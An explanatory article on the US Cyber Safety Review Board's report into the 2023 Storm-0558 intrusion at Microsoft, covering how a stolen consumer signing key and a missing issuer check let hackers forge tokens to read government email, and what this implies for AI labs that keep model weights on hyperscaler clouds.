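# The Storm-0558 report on Microsoft and what it implies for AI labs that keep model weights with cloud providers

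## Model weights, cloud providers and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, the group broke into email accounts hosted in Microsoft's cloud, including those of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated and concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

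The review is about email and does not mention AI models. It still matters to AI companies because labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models largely on computers owned by hyperscalers, a term that chiefly means Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and often Oracle too. What should a lab that depends on these companies conclude from a government board's finding that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate?

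The board examined a single intrusion at Microsoft, which exposed email. A lab that applies the board's finding to its own model weights has to assume that the finding also applies to its other cloud providers, that it still holds in late 2026, and that a weakness that exposed mailboxes could also expose a trained model. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

### Why labs keep their weights on rented machines

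Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. To run the finished model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines these with the weights, layer after layer, to produce an answer. The software for this is fairly ordinary, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive from an electronics shop.

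A company can cancel a stolen signing key, but it cannot take back stolen emails or model weights. In the 2023 intrusion, Storm-0558 had a stolen Microsoft key of the kind providers use to sign access tokens, the digital passes that their services accept as real. After Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, the hackers still had the emails they had already downloaded, and they almost immediately turned to phishing to regain access. A lab can ban a customer who misuses its model or correct a fault in the next version, but neither step affects a stolen copy on someone else's machines, and whoever holds that copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models come out, though that does little to address worries about what the model can help someone do.

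At least one lab has delayed training to lower this risk. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had put off training a new base model while it strengthened its protections against weight theft.

AI labs keep their weights with cloud providers mostly because they cannot get enough computing power any other way. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found in the same prospectus that computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The company has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Getting capacity quickly matters as much as paying for it. OpenAI had to stagger the release of its GPT-4.5 model in February 2025 because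 it had "run out of GPUs", the chips that do most AI computing, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. When Anthropic (2026) announced a larger deal with Amazon in April, it admitted that consumer growth had made its service less reliable at peak hours, and it expected the deal to bring meaningful new capacity within three months. A lab that started building its own data centre that spring could hardly have added capacity as quickly.

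Anthropic has since begun to move some way towards its own facilities, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, outside partners will obtain the buildings and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. This arrangement may free Anthropic from a hyperscaler's software, but another company's employees would still work next to the machines.

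### Who hosts whom

Amazon is Anthropic's main host. In the April announcement, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" and committed more than $100 billion over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. It was then using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic also trains and runs its Claude models on Google's and Nvidia's chips, and sells access to them through all three of the largest clouds. Microsoft's announcement of its Claude service says the models run in its Azure cloud and Anthropic operates them. Business customers there can sign in through Entra ID, the successor to the enterprise identity system that was involved in the 2023 intrusion. A forged sign-in would let an impostor use Claude at a customer's expense, a much smaller loss than a copy of the weights.

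The list has grown in 2026. Between May and October, Anthropic agreed to a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. In August, it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a cloud company that had just launched (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*).

OpenAI began with a single host and now also uses several. Microsoft's Azure was its exclusive data centre provider until January 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025). Under terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April, and that OpenAI also posted, Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", but OpenAI may now serve its products from any cloud. By then OpenAI had already spread its computing well beyond Microsoft. It uses AWS, with all the capacity in that agreement due before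 the end of 2026. Built In also lists Oracle, CoreWeave (a specialist in renting out AI chips) and Google as suppliers.

Several hosts are better than one for a lab worried about running short of chips, but worse for a lab worried about theft. A machine needs access to a model's weights to run it, so each host that runs the model adds a place where a thief might find them, and a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has an independent 1% chance per year that the weights will be stolen from it. The lab's annual risk is then 1% with one host and 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, with four. The real chances are unknown and surely differ from host to host, and the lab can keep its most sensitive models off the hosts it trusts least. But a lab that responds to the board's report by adding a second provider remains just as exposed to Microsoft unless it also takes its weights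 out of Azure.

### Tenants, the control plane and the trust boundary

A cloud provider runs large pools of machines and storage and gives each customer a separate area within them, called a tenant. The customer is often called a tenant too. A lab as big as Anthropic may have whole clusters of machines to itself, but it is still a tenant as long as the provider's software controls who can start those machines and open the storage attached to them.

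The software that makes these decisions is the control plane, the provider's systems that grant access, start machines and manage storage for all tenants. Suppose an engineer at a lab asks the provider for a thousand machines to run a new model. An identity service checks who is asking and what that person may do, a scheduler finds free machines, and other services start them and connect them to the storage that holds the weights. The same systems handle requests from every other customer, so the separation between tenants depends largely on the control plane making correct decisions. An intruder who can issue orders to it, or pass off orders as coming from the tenant's own administrator, does not need to break through that separation. Robert Silvers and Dmitri Alperovitch, the chair and deputy chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board, had this in mind when they wrote that an attacker who compromises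 a cloud provider can quickly get into position to compromise its customers.

A trust boundary separates the parties a security design relies on from those it tries to withstand. Most cloud customers put the provider on the trusted side, usually without thinking about it. They choose strong passwords and keep their laptops clean, and they assume the provider will reject forged credentials. Storm-0558 broke into the personal email of Don Bacon, a member of the House of Representatives. The FBI told him that he had made no mistake and that his phone and computers were safe. The fault lay with a compromise at Microsoft, so better security habits on his part would not have kept the hackers out.

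A lab can instead include its cloud provider among the parties its security must withstand. Such a system is harder to build, and whether it is worth the effort depends on how the lab expects the provider to fail.

### Three ways a provider can fail its customer

Outsiders can hack a cloud provider, a rogue employee can misuse legitimate access, or the provider's leadership can decide to take what a customer has stored. People who say that a lab "cannot trust" its cloud provider often fail to distinguish these threats, though the relevant evidence and remedies differ for each.

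The Storm-0558 case is evidence about the risk of outsiders hacking a cloud provider. Microsoft was a victim, and nobody has suggested that its management wanted Chinese intelligence to read the Commerce Secretary's email. The case provides little evidence about the risk from rogue staff. Microsoft's 46 hypotheses included an insider stealing the key when it was created. Its investigators found no evidence of a malicious insider, and the company considers one unlikely, but this doesn't rule one out because Microsoft has not established how the hackers obtained the key.

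The worry that a provider's leadership might decide to take a lab's weights comes from the conflicting interests of labs and their hosts, not from the 2023 case. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) raised the question of how long labs will rely for computing on partners that are also competitors. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, and might learn things about its business that would help them compete. Neither warning is about theft of weights, and providers have strong reasons not to steal them. All three companies have invested heavily in Anthropic, and a cloud business caught stealing from its customers would lose most of them. Microsoft also holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, so it probably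 already has contractual access to much of what its management might want from OpenAI.

Good monitoring by the provider can catch hackers and rogue employees, but the people who run the provider could switch it off. A contract binds those people but does nothing to stop a hacker. A hacker who gains full control of the control plane temporarily has the same powers over a tenant as the provider itself, so a technical defence that would hold against a dishonest provider should also hold against a hacked one. This gives a lab a reason to care about such defences even if it thinks its hosts are perfectly honest. It is also the main reason a finding about Microsoft's competence can bear on a question that people usually treat as one of trust.

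### The board and its review

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, in Executive Order 14028, and the Secretary of Homeland Security chartered it that September. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) describes its role as advisory only. Like the panels that investigate plane crashes, the board was meant to examine serious incidents, work out what went wrong and publish recommendations. Its first two reviews dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software, and with an extortion gang known as Lapsus$. Its third dealt with the Microsoft case. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

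The board included government officials and private experts. Lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security screened the members for conflicts of interest before the Microsoft review, and the department recused four of them, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a set of questions and answers from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Of the twelve members who took part, eight represented government bodies, including the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Defense. The other four came from a bank, the telecoms company Verizon, a think tank and a non-profit that writes security standards, so none of them worked for Microsoft or one of its large cloud rivals.

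CISA confirmed that the board had no subpoena power and relied on voluntary cooperation for testimony and documents. It noted that the administration had backed a bill to give the board a limited subpoena power. The lack of one seems to have done modest harm in this review. Silvers and Alperovitch thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation. But when the board asked in writing about the company's plans to update a public statement on the intrusion, Microsoft answered that describing them would disclose privileged legal advice, and the board had no means to press further. The 20 organisations the board heard from included Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM, as well as security firms, government agencies and two of the victims, the State and Commerce Departments. The board also had to rely on what the other cloud providers chose to tell it about their own defences.

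The board's report is dated 20 March 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security released it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. Only the first two of the report's 25 recommendations address Microsoft alone. The rest address cloud providers in general, standards bodies and the government, which suggests that the board thought the problem extended beyond Microsoft, even though it criticized Microsoft most harshly.

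According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and used it to forge access tokens. Because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's systems, these tokens also opened the mailboxes of businesses and government departments. From May 2023 the hackers entered accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts around the world. Their targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and R. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department's security staff noticed something odd on 15 June and alerted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft did not work out until 26 June that someone was forging tokens with one of its keys. When the board finished its review nine months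 later, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

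## How one stolen signing key opened many tenants

Microsoft's mail servers accepted Storm-0558's forged tokens because they carried valid signatures. Microsoft had left the 2016 consumer key in service years past its planned retirement, and its business email system did not check whether a consumer key had signed a token.

### What a signature proves

When someone signs in to webmail, the provider's identity system checks the password, and sometimes a code from a phone, then issues an access token. The token is a short piece of text that lists the account, the service it is for, the identity system that issued it and the time it expires. The identity system attaches a signature, a number calculated from the text with a private signing key. The browser sends the token to the mail service, which checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox. Because the mail service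 doesn't handle the password or need to contact the identity system to verify each token, one identity system can serve many applications.

The stolen key was for RSA, a common signature scheme, according to the key's public details in *Compromised Microsoft Key*, a July 2023 analysis by the cloud security company Wiz. An RSA public key is a pair of numbers, n and e. The private key is a third number, d. To sign a token, the identity system condenses the token's text into a number h and calculates the signature s = hᵈ mod n, the remainder after dividing hᵈ by n. The service then calculates sᵉ mod n and accepts the signature if the result is h.

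If n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and h = 4, the signature is 16, because 4⁷ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The service cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This equals h, so the signature is valid. Anyone could work out d from numbers this small. In real use, n typically has more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can recover d from it, although Microsoft's investigators considered whether the hackers had a quantum computer that could.

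The check uses only the numbers, so it cannot show who signed the token. Someone who has stolen d can write a token for any account the key covers and give it a signature as valid as the provider's own. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) calls this token forgery. A phone code doesn't protect the victim, because the thief skips the sign-in where it would be required. The thief can also forge the token on a private computer, so the identity system has no record of issuing it.

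A thief with an identity provider's signing key can go straight to the accounts. Wiz compared such keys with the ones that prove a website's identity. A thief with google.com's website key would still have to pose as a Google server before gaining much from it.

### A key that outlived its retirement date

Providers limit the damage from a stolen key by rotating their keys. They start signing with a new key, wait for tokens signed with the old one to expire, and then remove the old public key from the list that services consult. Only the last step protects customers, because services keep accepting signatures made with the old key until the provider removes it, even if the identity system stopped using it years ago.

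Microsoft ran two identity systems, one for consumers and one for businesses and governments. The consumer system was more than 20 years old. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had automated key rotation in the enterprise system and intended to do the same in the consumer system, but had not done so before the intrusion. Staff rotated the consumer keys infrequently and by hand until 2021, when they stopped altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process.

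Microsoft stopped rotating keys manually before its automatic process was ready. The decision is understandable, because a mistake during rotation can lock out many people at once, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. But Microsoft also had no system for alerting the responsible teams to the age of their active keys.

Wiz searched old copies of Microsoft's public key lists and found that the stolen key's certificate ran from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this because of difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. The certificate's expiry evidently did not disable the key, which still worked in June 2023. Microsoft described the key as "inactive", apparently because its own systems were no longer supposed to sign with it, but customers remained at risk while services still accepted its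 signatures.

Wiz calculated in its September 2023 follow-up, *Storm-0558 Update*, that the key had been in use for more than seven years, and recommended replacing signing keys every few weeks. It also found another Microsoft signing key still on a list where it had appeared in October 2022, so at least one key had gone most of a year without replacement, even after the general clean-up that followed the intrusion.

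### How a consumer key opened business email

A stolen consumer key should not have worked on State Department accounts, because enterprise accounts had their own signing keys in a separate system. Microsoft kept the two sets apart for years. In September 2018, it began publishing the public keys for both at the same address, because customers wanted applications that accepted both personal and work accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) identifies this change as the source of the flaw that let the consumer key work on enterprise accounts.

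A service that used the shared list could no longer just check that one of the listed keys had signed a token. It also had to check that the key was allowed to sign tokens for that type of account, which it could do by comparing the issuer named in the token with the issuer listed beside the key. A token for a government employee signed with a consumer key would fail that comparison.

Microsoft documented the requirement but did not add the new comparison to the software library it supplied for checking signatures. When the company moved its mail systems to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed the library performed all the necessary checks, so they did not add the comparison themselves. From then until the summer of 2023, the mail systems would accept a request for enterprise email signed with a consumer key.

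Wiz argued that documentation is a poor safeguard when the default is unsafe, because if Microsoft's own developers could misunderstand it, so could any customer. Microsoft added the missing check to its library on 12 July 2023, the day after it first disclosed the intrusion.

If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule, the change to the mail system a year later could not have made that key more powerful. Microsoft suspects but has not shown that the hackers already had the key in 2021. If so, Microsoft extended the key's reach to business mailboxes as well as personal ones without knowing that it had been stolen. If a customer had asked in 2021 what a consumer key could open, an accurate answer would have been badly wrong by the end of 2022. Any lab that keeps an inventory of which credentials can reach its weights has the same problem, because its provider can change what a credential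 opens without touching the credential.

Nobody outside the group knows how it discovered that its key worked on enterprise mail. Microsoft told the board that the hackers may have found out by trial and error, and that they had been studying Microsoft's technology in test tenants. Wiz suggested that the group could have read the code of Microsoft's open-source library, noticed the missing check and guessed that at least some developers had failed to add it.

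Another design flaw let the hackers renew their access. Microsoft's webmail system issued a new token to anyone who presented an earlier one from the same source. Microsoft stopped these renewals on 26 June, blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in webmail on 27 June, and finished replacing the key on 29 June. On 3 July it blocked the key for the affected consumer accounts, to stop the use of tokens already issued. The board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that Microsoft only discovered the key's role on 26 June. Microsoft's dates seem more likely to be right.

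### What the hackers could reach and what they took

The key and the flaw together let Storm-0558 open essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, the email service Microsoft hosts for organisations. The hackers used very little of this access. They entered 22 organisations, including government agencies and three think tanks, and 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims outside the United States included four government bodies, three private companies and four educational institutions. CISA described the stolen data as unclassified, according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*.

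The board counted 13 compromised accounts at the State Department. Staff had found six of them by 19 June, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. If the count is complete, the roughly 60,000 emails taken from the department average about 4,600 per account, which suggests that the hackers copied the mailboxes they chose in full.

Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of discovery. The board agreed that the hackers were selective and thought they also prioritised urgent material. Neither named a technical barrier that kept the hackers out of the remaining mailboxes. The short list of victims is therefore good evidence of what Chinese intelligence wanted in the early summer of 2023, but not of how well Microsoft separated its tenants. A group with other interests could have used the same key against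 different organisations.

The figures may also be too low. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but it based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days, and the board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier.

### Wiz's case for a wider reach

Microsoft's first public statements dealt only with email. Wiz used public information to find out what else the stolen key could have given access to. Its researchers looked up the lists of public keys that different types of application use, then checked archived copies and found one key that had been removed between 27 June and 5 July 2023. That key's digital fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The researchers could then see which applications relied on a list that contained it.

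Applications were exposed if they accepted personal accounts through the newer version of the sign-in protocol. A thief could enter them as any personal user, and also as a business user if the developers had left out the issuer check, as Microsoft's mail team had. Applications that used an older version of the protocol, or that were open only to one organisation's staff, were safe. Those that admitted staff from any organisation but no personal accounts were also safe, unless their developers had pointed them at the shared list by mistake. Wiz named SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive among the exposed products, along with customers' own applications that offer a "Login with Microsoft" button. Some of these hold files, which are closer than messages to what a lab would worry about, though a tool restricted to the lab's own staff would normally have been safe.

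Microsoft first called many of Wiz's claims "speculative and not evidence-based", according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs*. Wiz replied that Microsoft's security response team had reviewed and validated the post. In a milder statement, Microsoft then called the scenarios hypothetical and said it had not seen them happen. Shir Tamari, who wrote the analysis, said that Microsoft's engineers had corrected it and that "eventually they approved everything", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told CyberScoop he thought the analysis was "unimpeachable".

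Wiz and Microsoft were largely addressing different questions. Wiz described what the key could do, and Microsoft answered with what it had seen the hackers do, so both could be right. TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too* reports Microsoft's narrower technical point that the flaw affected only applications that accepted personal accounts and also had the validation error. This accurately describes where a consumer key could open a business account, but it would understate the key's full reach. A consumer key is the correct key for personal accounts, so even a flawless check would accept it, and Storm-0558 needed no validation error to read personal mail on Outlook.com.

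Microsoft saw no wider use of the key, but it could see much less of what happened in its customers' applications than in its own products. It had extensive logs for its products and had tracked the group's activity, and it told the board it was confident the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online. The hackers could forge tokens without contacting Microsoft, however, so a token forged for a customer's application would leave a trace only in that application, and Wiz found that most application owners do not log which key signed a token. Some applications also keep a local copy of the key list and would have kept accepting the stolen key until they refreshed it. In September Wiz asked whether even Microsoft's own records went back far enough to rule out earlier forgeries, since the hackers might have held the key for two years.

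By March 2024, Microsoft had confirmed that its library lacked the issuer check, and the board had concluded that Storm-0558 could have used the key against other Microsoft cloud applications and against outside applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in system. No public evidence shows that it did.

### Eight mechanisms that might have changed the outcome

The board's sixth recommendation lists eight technical mechanisms for cloud providers, each already in use by at least one major provider. The board added in a footnote that each would have helped to prevent this intrusion, reduce its impact or detect it. It did not sort the mechanisms by effect, but the published facts support a rough sorting.

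| Mechanism | How it works | Likely effect on this intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | The provider records each token it issues and checks the record at every access | Prevented |
| Automated key rotation | Software replaces keys often, for example monthly, and removes the old ones | Prevented, unless the theft was recent |
| Isolated key storage | Keys stay in separate systems, ideally in dedicated hardware | Probably prevented |
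| Per-customer keys | Each tenant has its own signing key | Narrowed, if services checked which key belonged to which tenant |
| Common libraries | All the provider's services check tokens with the same code | Narrowed to personal accounts, if the code was right |
| Proprietary token data | The provider's tokens contain a detail that a forger may miss | Probably revealed |
| Linkable tokens | Logs connect each token to the sign-in that produced it | Revealed sooner, to customers who read the logs |
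| Bound tokens | Each token works only for a particular session or request | Neither prevented nor narrowed; a quicker diagnosis |

Stateful tokens are arguably the strongest defense because they work no matter how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft's database would have no record of a token the company never issued, even if the token's signature was valid. Microsoft's analysts eventually made a similar check by hand, and began to suspect forgery when the access they were seeing did not match tokens in the company's logs. Automating the check means looking up a record every time someone uses a token, which loses much of the convenience of signatures. The board also noted that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a provider's sign-in system, so it would not have protected the customers' applications on Wiz's list.

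The board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for ageing keys. The hackers might still have been able to steal a newer key by the same unknown route. Even then, monthly rotation would have cut them off partway through the intrusion, which lasted about six weeks, and forced them to steal another key.

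How long a key should remain valid also depends on how many customers it covers. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for US agencies and cloud providers, bases its recommended periods partly on whether a key serves more than one tenant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the final version on 15 September 2026, according to its *News & Updates*.

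The case for isolated storage rests on a guess about how the key was stolen. Microsoft thinks the key most likely left its secure environment through operational errors, and a hardware security module would have blocked that route. The module holds a private key and returns signatures without releasing the key, so an intruder who reaches it can request signatures while the access lasts but cannot take the key and use it elsewhere. Wiz acknowledged that such hardware might be impossible at Microsoft's scale. The board accepted that it may not always be viable and asked, in those cases, for some other form of isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible.

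Giving each customer a separate signing key would limit the damage from a stolen key only if services checked that the key matched the account. With both measures in place, Storm-0558 would have needed 22 thefts to enter 22 organisations. Microsoft already had separate sets of keys for consumers and enterprises, but the separation failed because the mail system never checked which set a key came from. Even with that check, separate keys for each tenant would do little to protect personal users, because Microsoft treats all consumer accounts as belonging to a single tenant.

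Common libraries are meant to make that check consistent. The board observed that Microsoft's services used a variety of libraries, which made correct validation harder and repairs slower. If Exchange Online had made the check correctly, the hackers could not have read the State and Commerce Departments' official email, although they could still have read personal accounts. A common library would not have been enough by itself, because the mail developers did use a Microsoft library and it lacked the check. If every Microsoft service had relied on that library, the flaw might have spread further, though Microsoft could then have fixed it everywhere with one update.

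Bound tokens are the weakest of the eight for this case. They make a stolen token useless to anyone but its rightful holder, which helps a good deal against ordinary token theft. But Storm-0558 could make its own tokens, and could presumably have bound them to itself. Bound tokens would have helped the investigators instead. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers were stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, and on its advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, particularly Apple ones. If stolen tokens could not have worked on other devices, both organisations would have had reason to drop that theory sooner.

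A genuine token can in principle be traced back to a user's sign-in. Microsoft's customers could not search for forged tokens, which have no such origin, because the logs available to them did not show how tokens were related. Even with better logs, an organisation would have needed staff to study them, and the board heard that few organisations examined their mailbox logs in any detail.

With proprietary token data, the provider includes a detail in its tokens that an outsider may not notice or reproduce. The board compared it to a canary in a coal mine but conceded that a careful forger might copy it. Storm-0558's enterprise tokens in 2023 already had a similar giveaway, since they were signed with a consumer key. Microsoft called this an obvious indicator because none of its own systems signs tokens that way, and used it to find the group's other activity once it knew what to look for.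 An automatic alert for that mismatch could have exposed the intrusion into business and government mailboxes as soon as it began.

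## What Microsoft could not detect, explain or promptly correct

Microsoft had no alert that detected the intrusion, so the first warning came from a customer. On 15 June 2023, security staff at the State Department noticed unusual access to the department's mail. The next day, a rule they had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, so the department rated the alerts as moderate. It still investigated, and contacted Microsoft that day. By 19 June it had confirmed that intruders were reading its email.

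### How the State Department noticed

Big Yellow Taxi used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes in Exchange Online. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the department's analysts had three years' experience with unusual access. They listed every application that opened the department's mailboxes, worked out how each one normally behaved, and wrote rules to flag anything different. The hackers' forged tokens passed as valid, so there were no failed sign-ins to notice, but this approach could still detect the unusual way they read the mail.

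CISA later tested whether the hackers could have avoided appearing in the log. It did not have the stolen key and could not forge a token, so it generated its own webmail tokens and imitated the rest of the hackers' method. It concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. Investigators then examined the hackers' tools and confirmed that the imitation was accurate, apart from the forgery.

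Any victim with the log could therefore have found the intrusion, but few, if any, besides the State Department had it. Microsoft sold the log as part of a premium auditing service, which the department received with a government licence called G5. Even with the log, the department missed one of its 13 compromised accounts until analysts studied a server that the hackers had rented from an American hosting company.

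Members of Congress wanted to know why a customer had found the intrusion before Microsoft did. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025) is the transcript of a June 2024 hearing where Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified. Smith told Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, "That's the way it should work," because no single organisation can see everything. He added that Microsoft had itself discovered Chinese intrusions at electricity and water companies. Thompson replied that the government was paying Microsoft to find the culprits.

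Smith's argument fits this intrusion poorly, though it is reasonable for many others, since a customer knows the habits of its own staff better than a provider does. The hackers presented every forged token to Microsoft's servers. The tokens were signed with a key that no Microsoft system still used, and only Microsoft could see this happening across all its customers. The board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

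### What the other victims could find out

On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. The company first reported that the hackers had entered and taken data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed that they had been inside since at least 6 June. Commerce did not have the G5 licence needed for the premium log. Microsoft switched the log on for the department but could not supply entries from before then because it had never collected them.

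Microsoft had other logs, which its own teams used to monitor hackers, and it told Commerce that some of its information came from them. Commerce asked for these logs so that it could assess the damage itself, including any to its bureaus. It received parts of its general audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The board concluded that the incomplete data kept Commerce from fully assessing the damage.

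The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre also could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the premium log. Microsoft first reported three affected British accounts and later found more victims. Such early errors are normal in a fast investigation, but customers without logs could not catch them.

Microsoft warned individual victims by text message, email and pop-up notice, but several took the warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his email looked fraudulent, so he changed his password without using the link in it. He learned of the break-in only when the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

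The date the hackers lost their access is uncertain. The board gives it as 24 June, citing an anonymised source and the July analysis by Microsoft (2023), but that analysis gives only later dates, the last of them 3 July. The analysis also lists the servers the hackers used to replay tokens, four of which first appeared on 28 or 29 June. The hackers had little reason to set up new servers if their key had stopped working days earlier. They may have been testing what still worked, though, since Microsoft told the board that it saw them try and fail to make new tokens. A victim searching its records for stolen mail would be wise to use the later dates.

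### Who gets the logs now

The Cyber Safety Review Board objected to providers charging extra for detailed security logs, writing in its fourth recommendation that "this course of business should stop." In its tenth, it asked cloud providers to agree on a minimum logging standard through a task force led by CISA. Providers would log every access to a customer's business data, including their own access, keep the logs for at least six months, and let the customer read them at no extra charge.

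Microsoft had already promised part of this in July 2023, before the board began its review. Its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* offered standard customers the detailed email access logs and more than 30 other types of log data that only premium customers had received. It also extended the default storage period for their logs from 90 to 180 days.

The email log arrived later than the extra storage. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security architect who expected standard customers to wait until September 2024 for MailItemsAccessed. Microsoft switched it on automatically for federal agencies in February 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*. Other standard customers began to get it that May. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft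 Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) noted that if an administrator had changed a mailbox's audit settings, someone had to reset or update them before the new entries would appear.

Premium customers still keep their logs for longer, with a default of one year that they can extend to ten, according to Microsoft. Microsoft does not turn on logs of users' searches by default, though it calls them critical for capturing hackers' behaviour. Directions on Microsoft (2023) noted that the company had stopped short of making log data free for all business customers.

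The new defaults would have helped Commerce greatly. In June 2023, its staff could have searched 180 days of mailbox logs, going back to the previous December, well before the first known access, though they would still have needed someone able to interpret the entries.

For an AI lab, the most important part of the tenth recommendation concerns the provider's own access. A lab can ask its own staff who opened a file, but unless the provider logs its own access and shares the log, the lab has almost no way to learn that one of the provider's engineers, or a hacker using that engineer's credentials, opened it. The log would not reveal everything, because Storm-0558's forged tokens named the customer's own users, so its visits would have looked like theirs. A hacker with enough control over the provider's systems might also be able to alter the log, since the provider writes it.

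### Forty-six hypotheses

On 27 June 2023, the day after it discovered the forgery, Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in its most senior leaders and its board of directors. Staff from several security teams drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the signing key. Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened again.

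Engineers can close a possible route and set an alarm on it without knowing whether anyone ever used it. So Microsoft may have closed the hackers' route even though it could not explain how they stole the key. But it could only close routes that its teams had thought of. In March 2024, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still investigating. It had found no sign of a break-in at the signing system itself, and it was still scanning its network for copies of the key.

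Missing logs were a large part of the problem, because a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place and there may be no other evidence of the theft. In its fifth recommendation, the Cyber Safety Review Board asks every cloud provider to log all access to its identity systems and to the private keys stored in them, and to analyse these logs continuously. Providers should keep the logs for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. The board suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

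Under this rule, when the investigation began in 2023, Microsoft would still have had records of access to the 2016 key going back to its first day in service. If someone took the key from the signing system, those records should show the theft. But if the key had accidentally leaked into some other file, the thief would have opened that file, and a log covering only the signing system would have missed it. The board seems to have had this possibility in mind when it also urged providers to collect forensic data on their corporate networks.

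### The engineer from Affirmed Networks

Microsoft's best lead is an earlier break-in by the same group. In April 2020, the company completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and other advanced networking. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already targeted an Affirmed engineer for expertise in that field and compromised the engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on the compromised device. The hackers captured an access token from the device and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that employee.

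The intruders had access between April and August 2021. Microsoft found that they had opened various documents in SharePoint, its file-sharing system, and judged that they were looking for information about identity systems and how Microsoft manages Azure. It believes they obtained sensitive authentication data.

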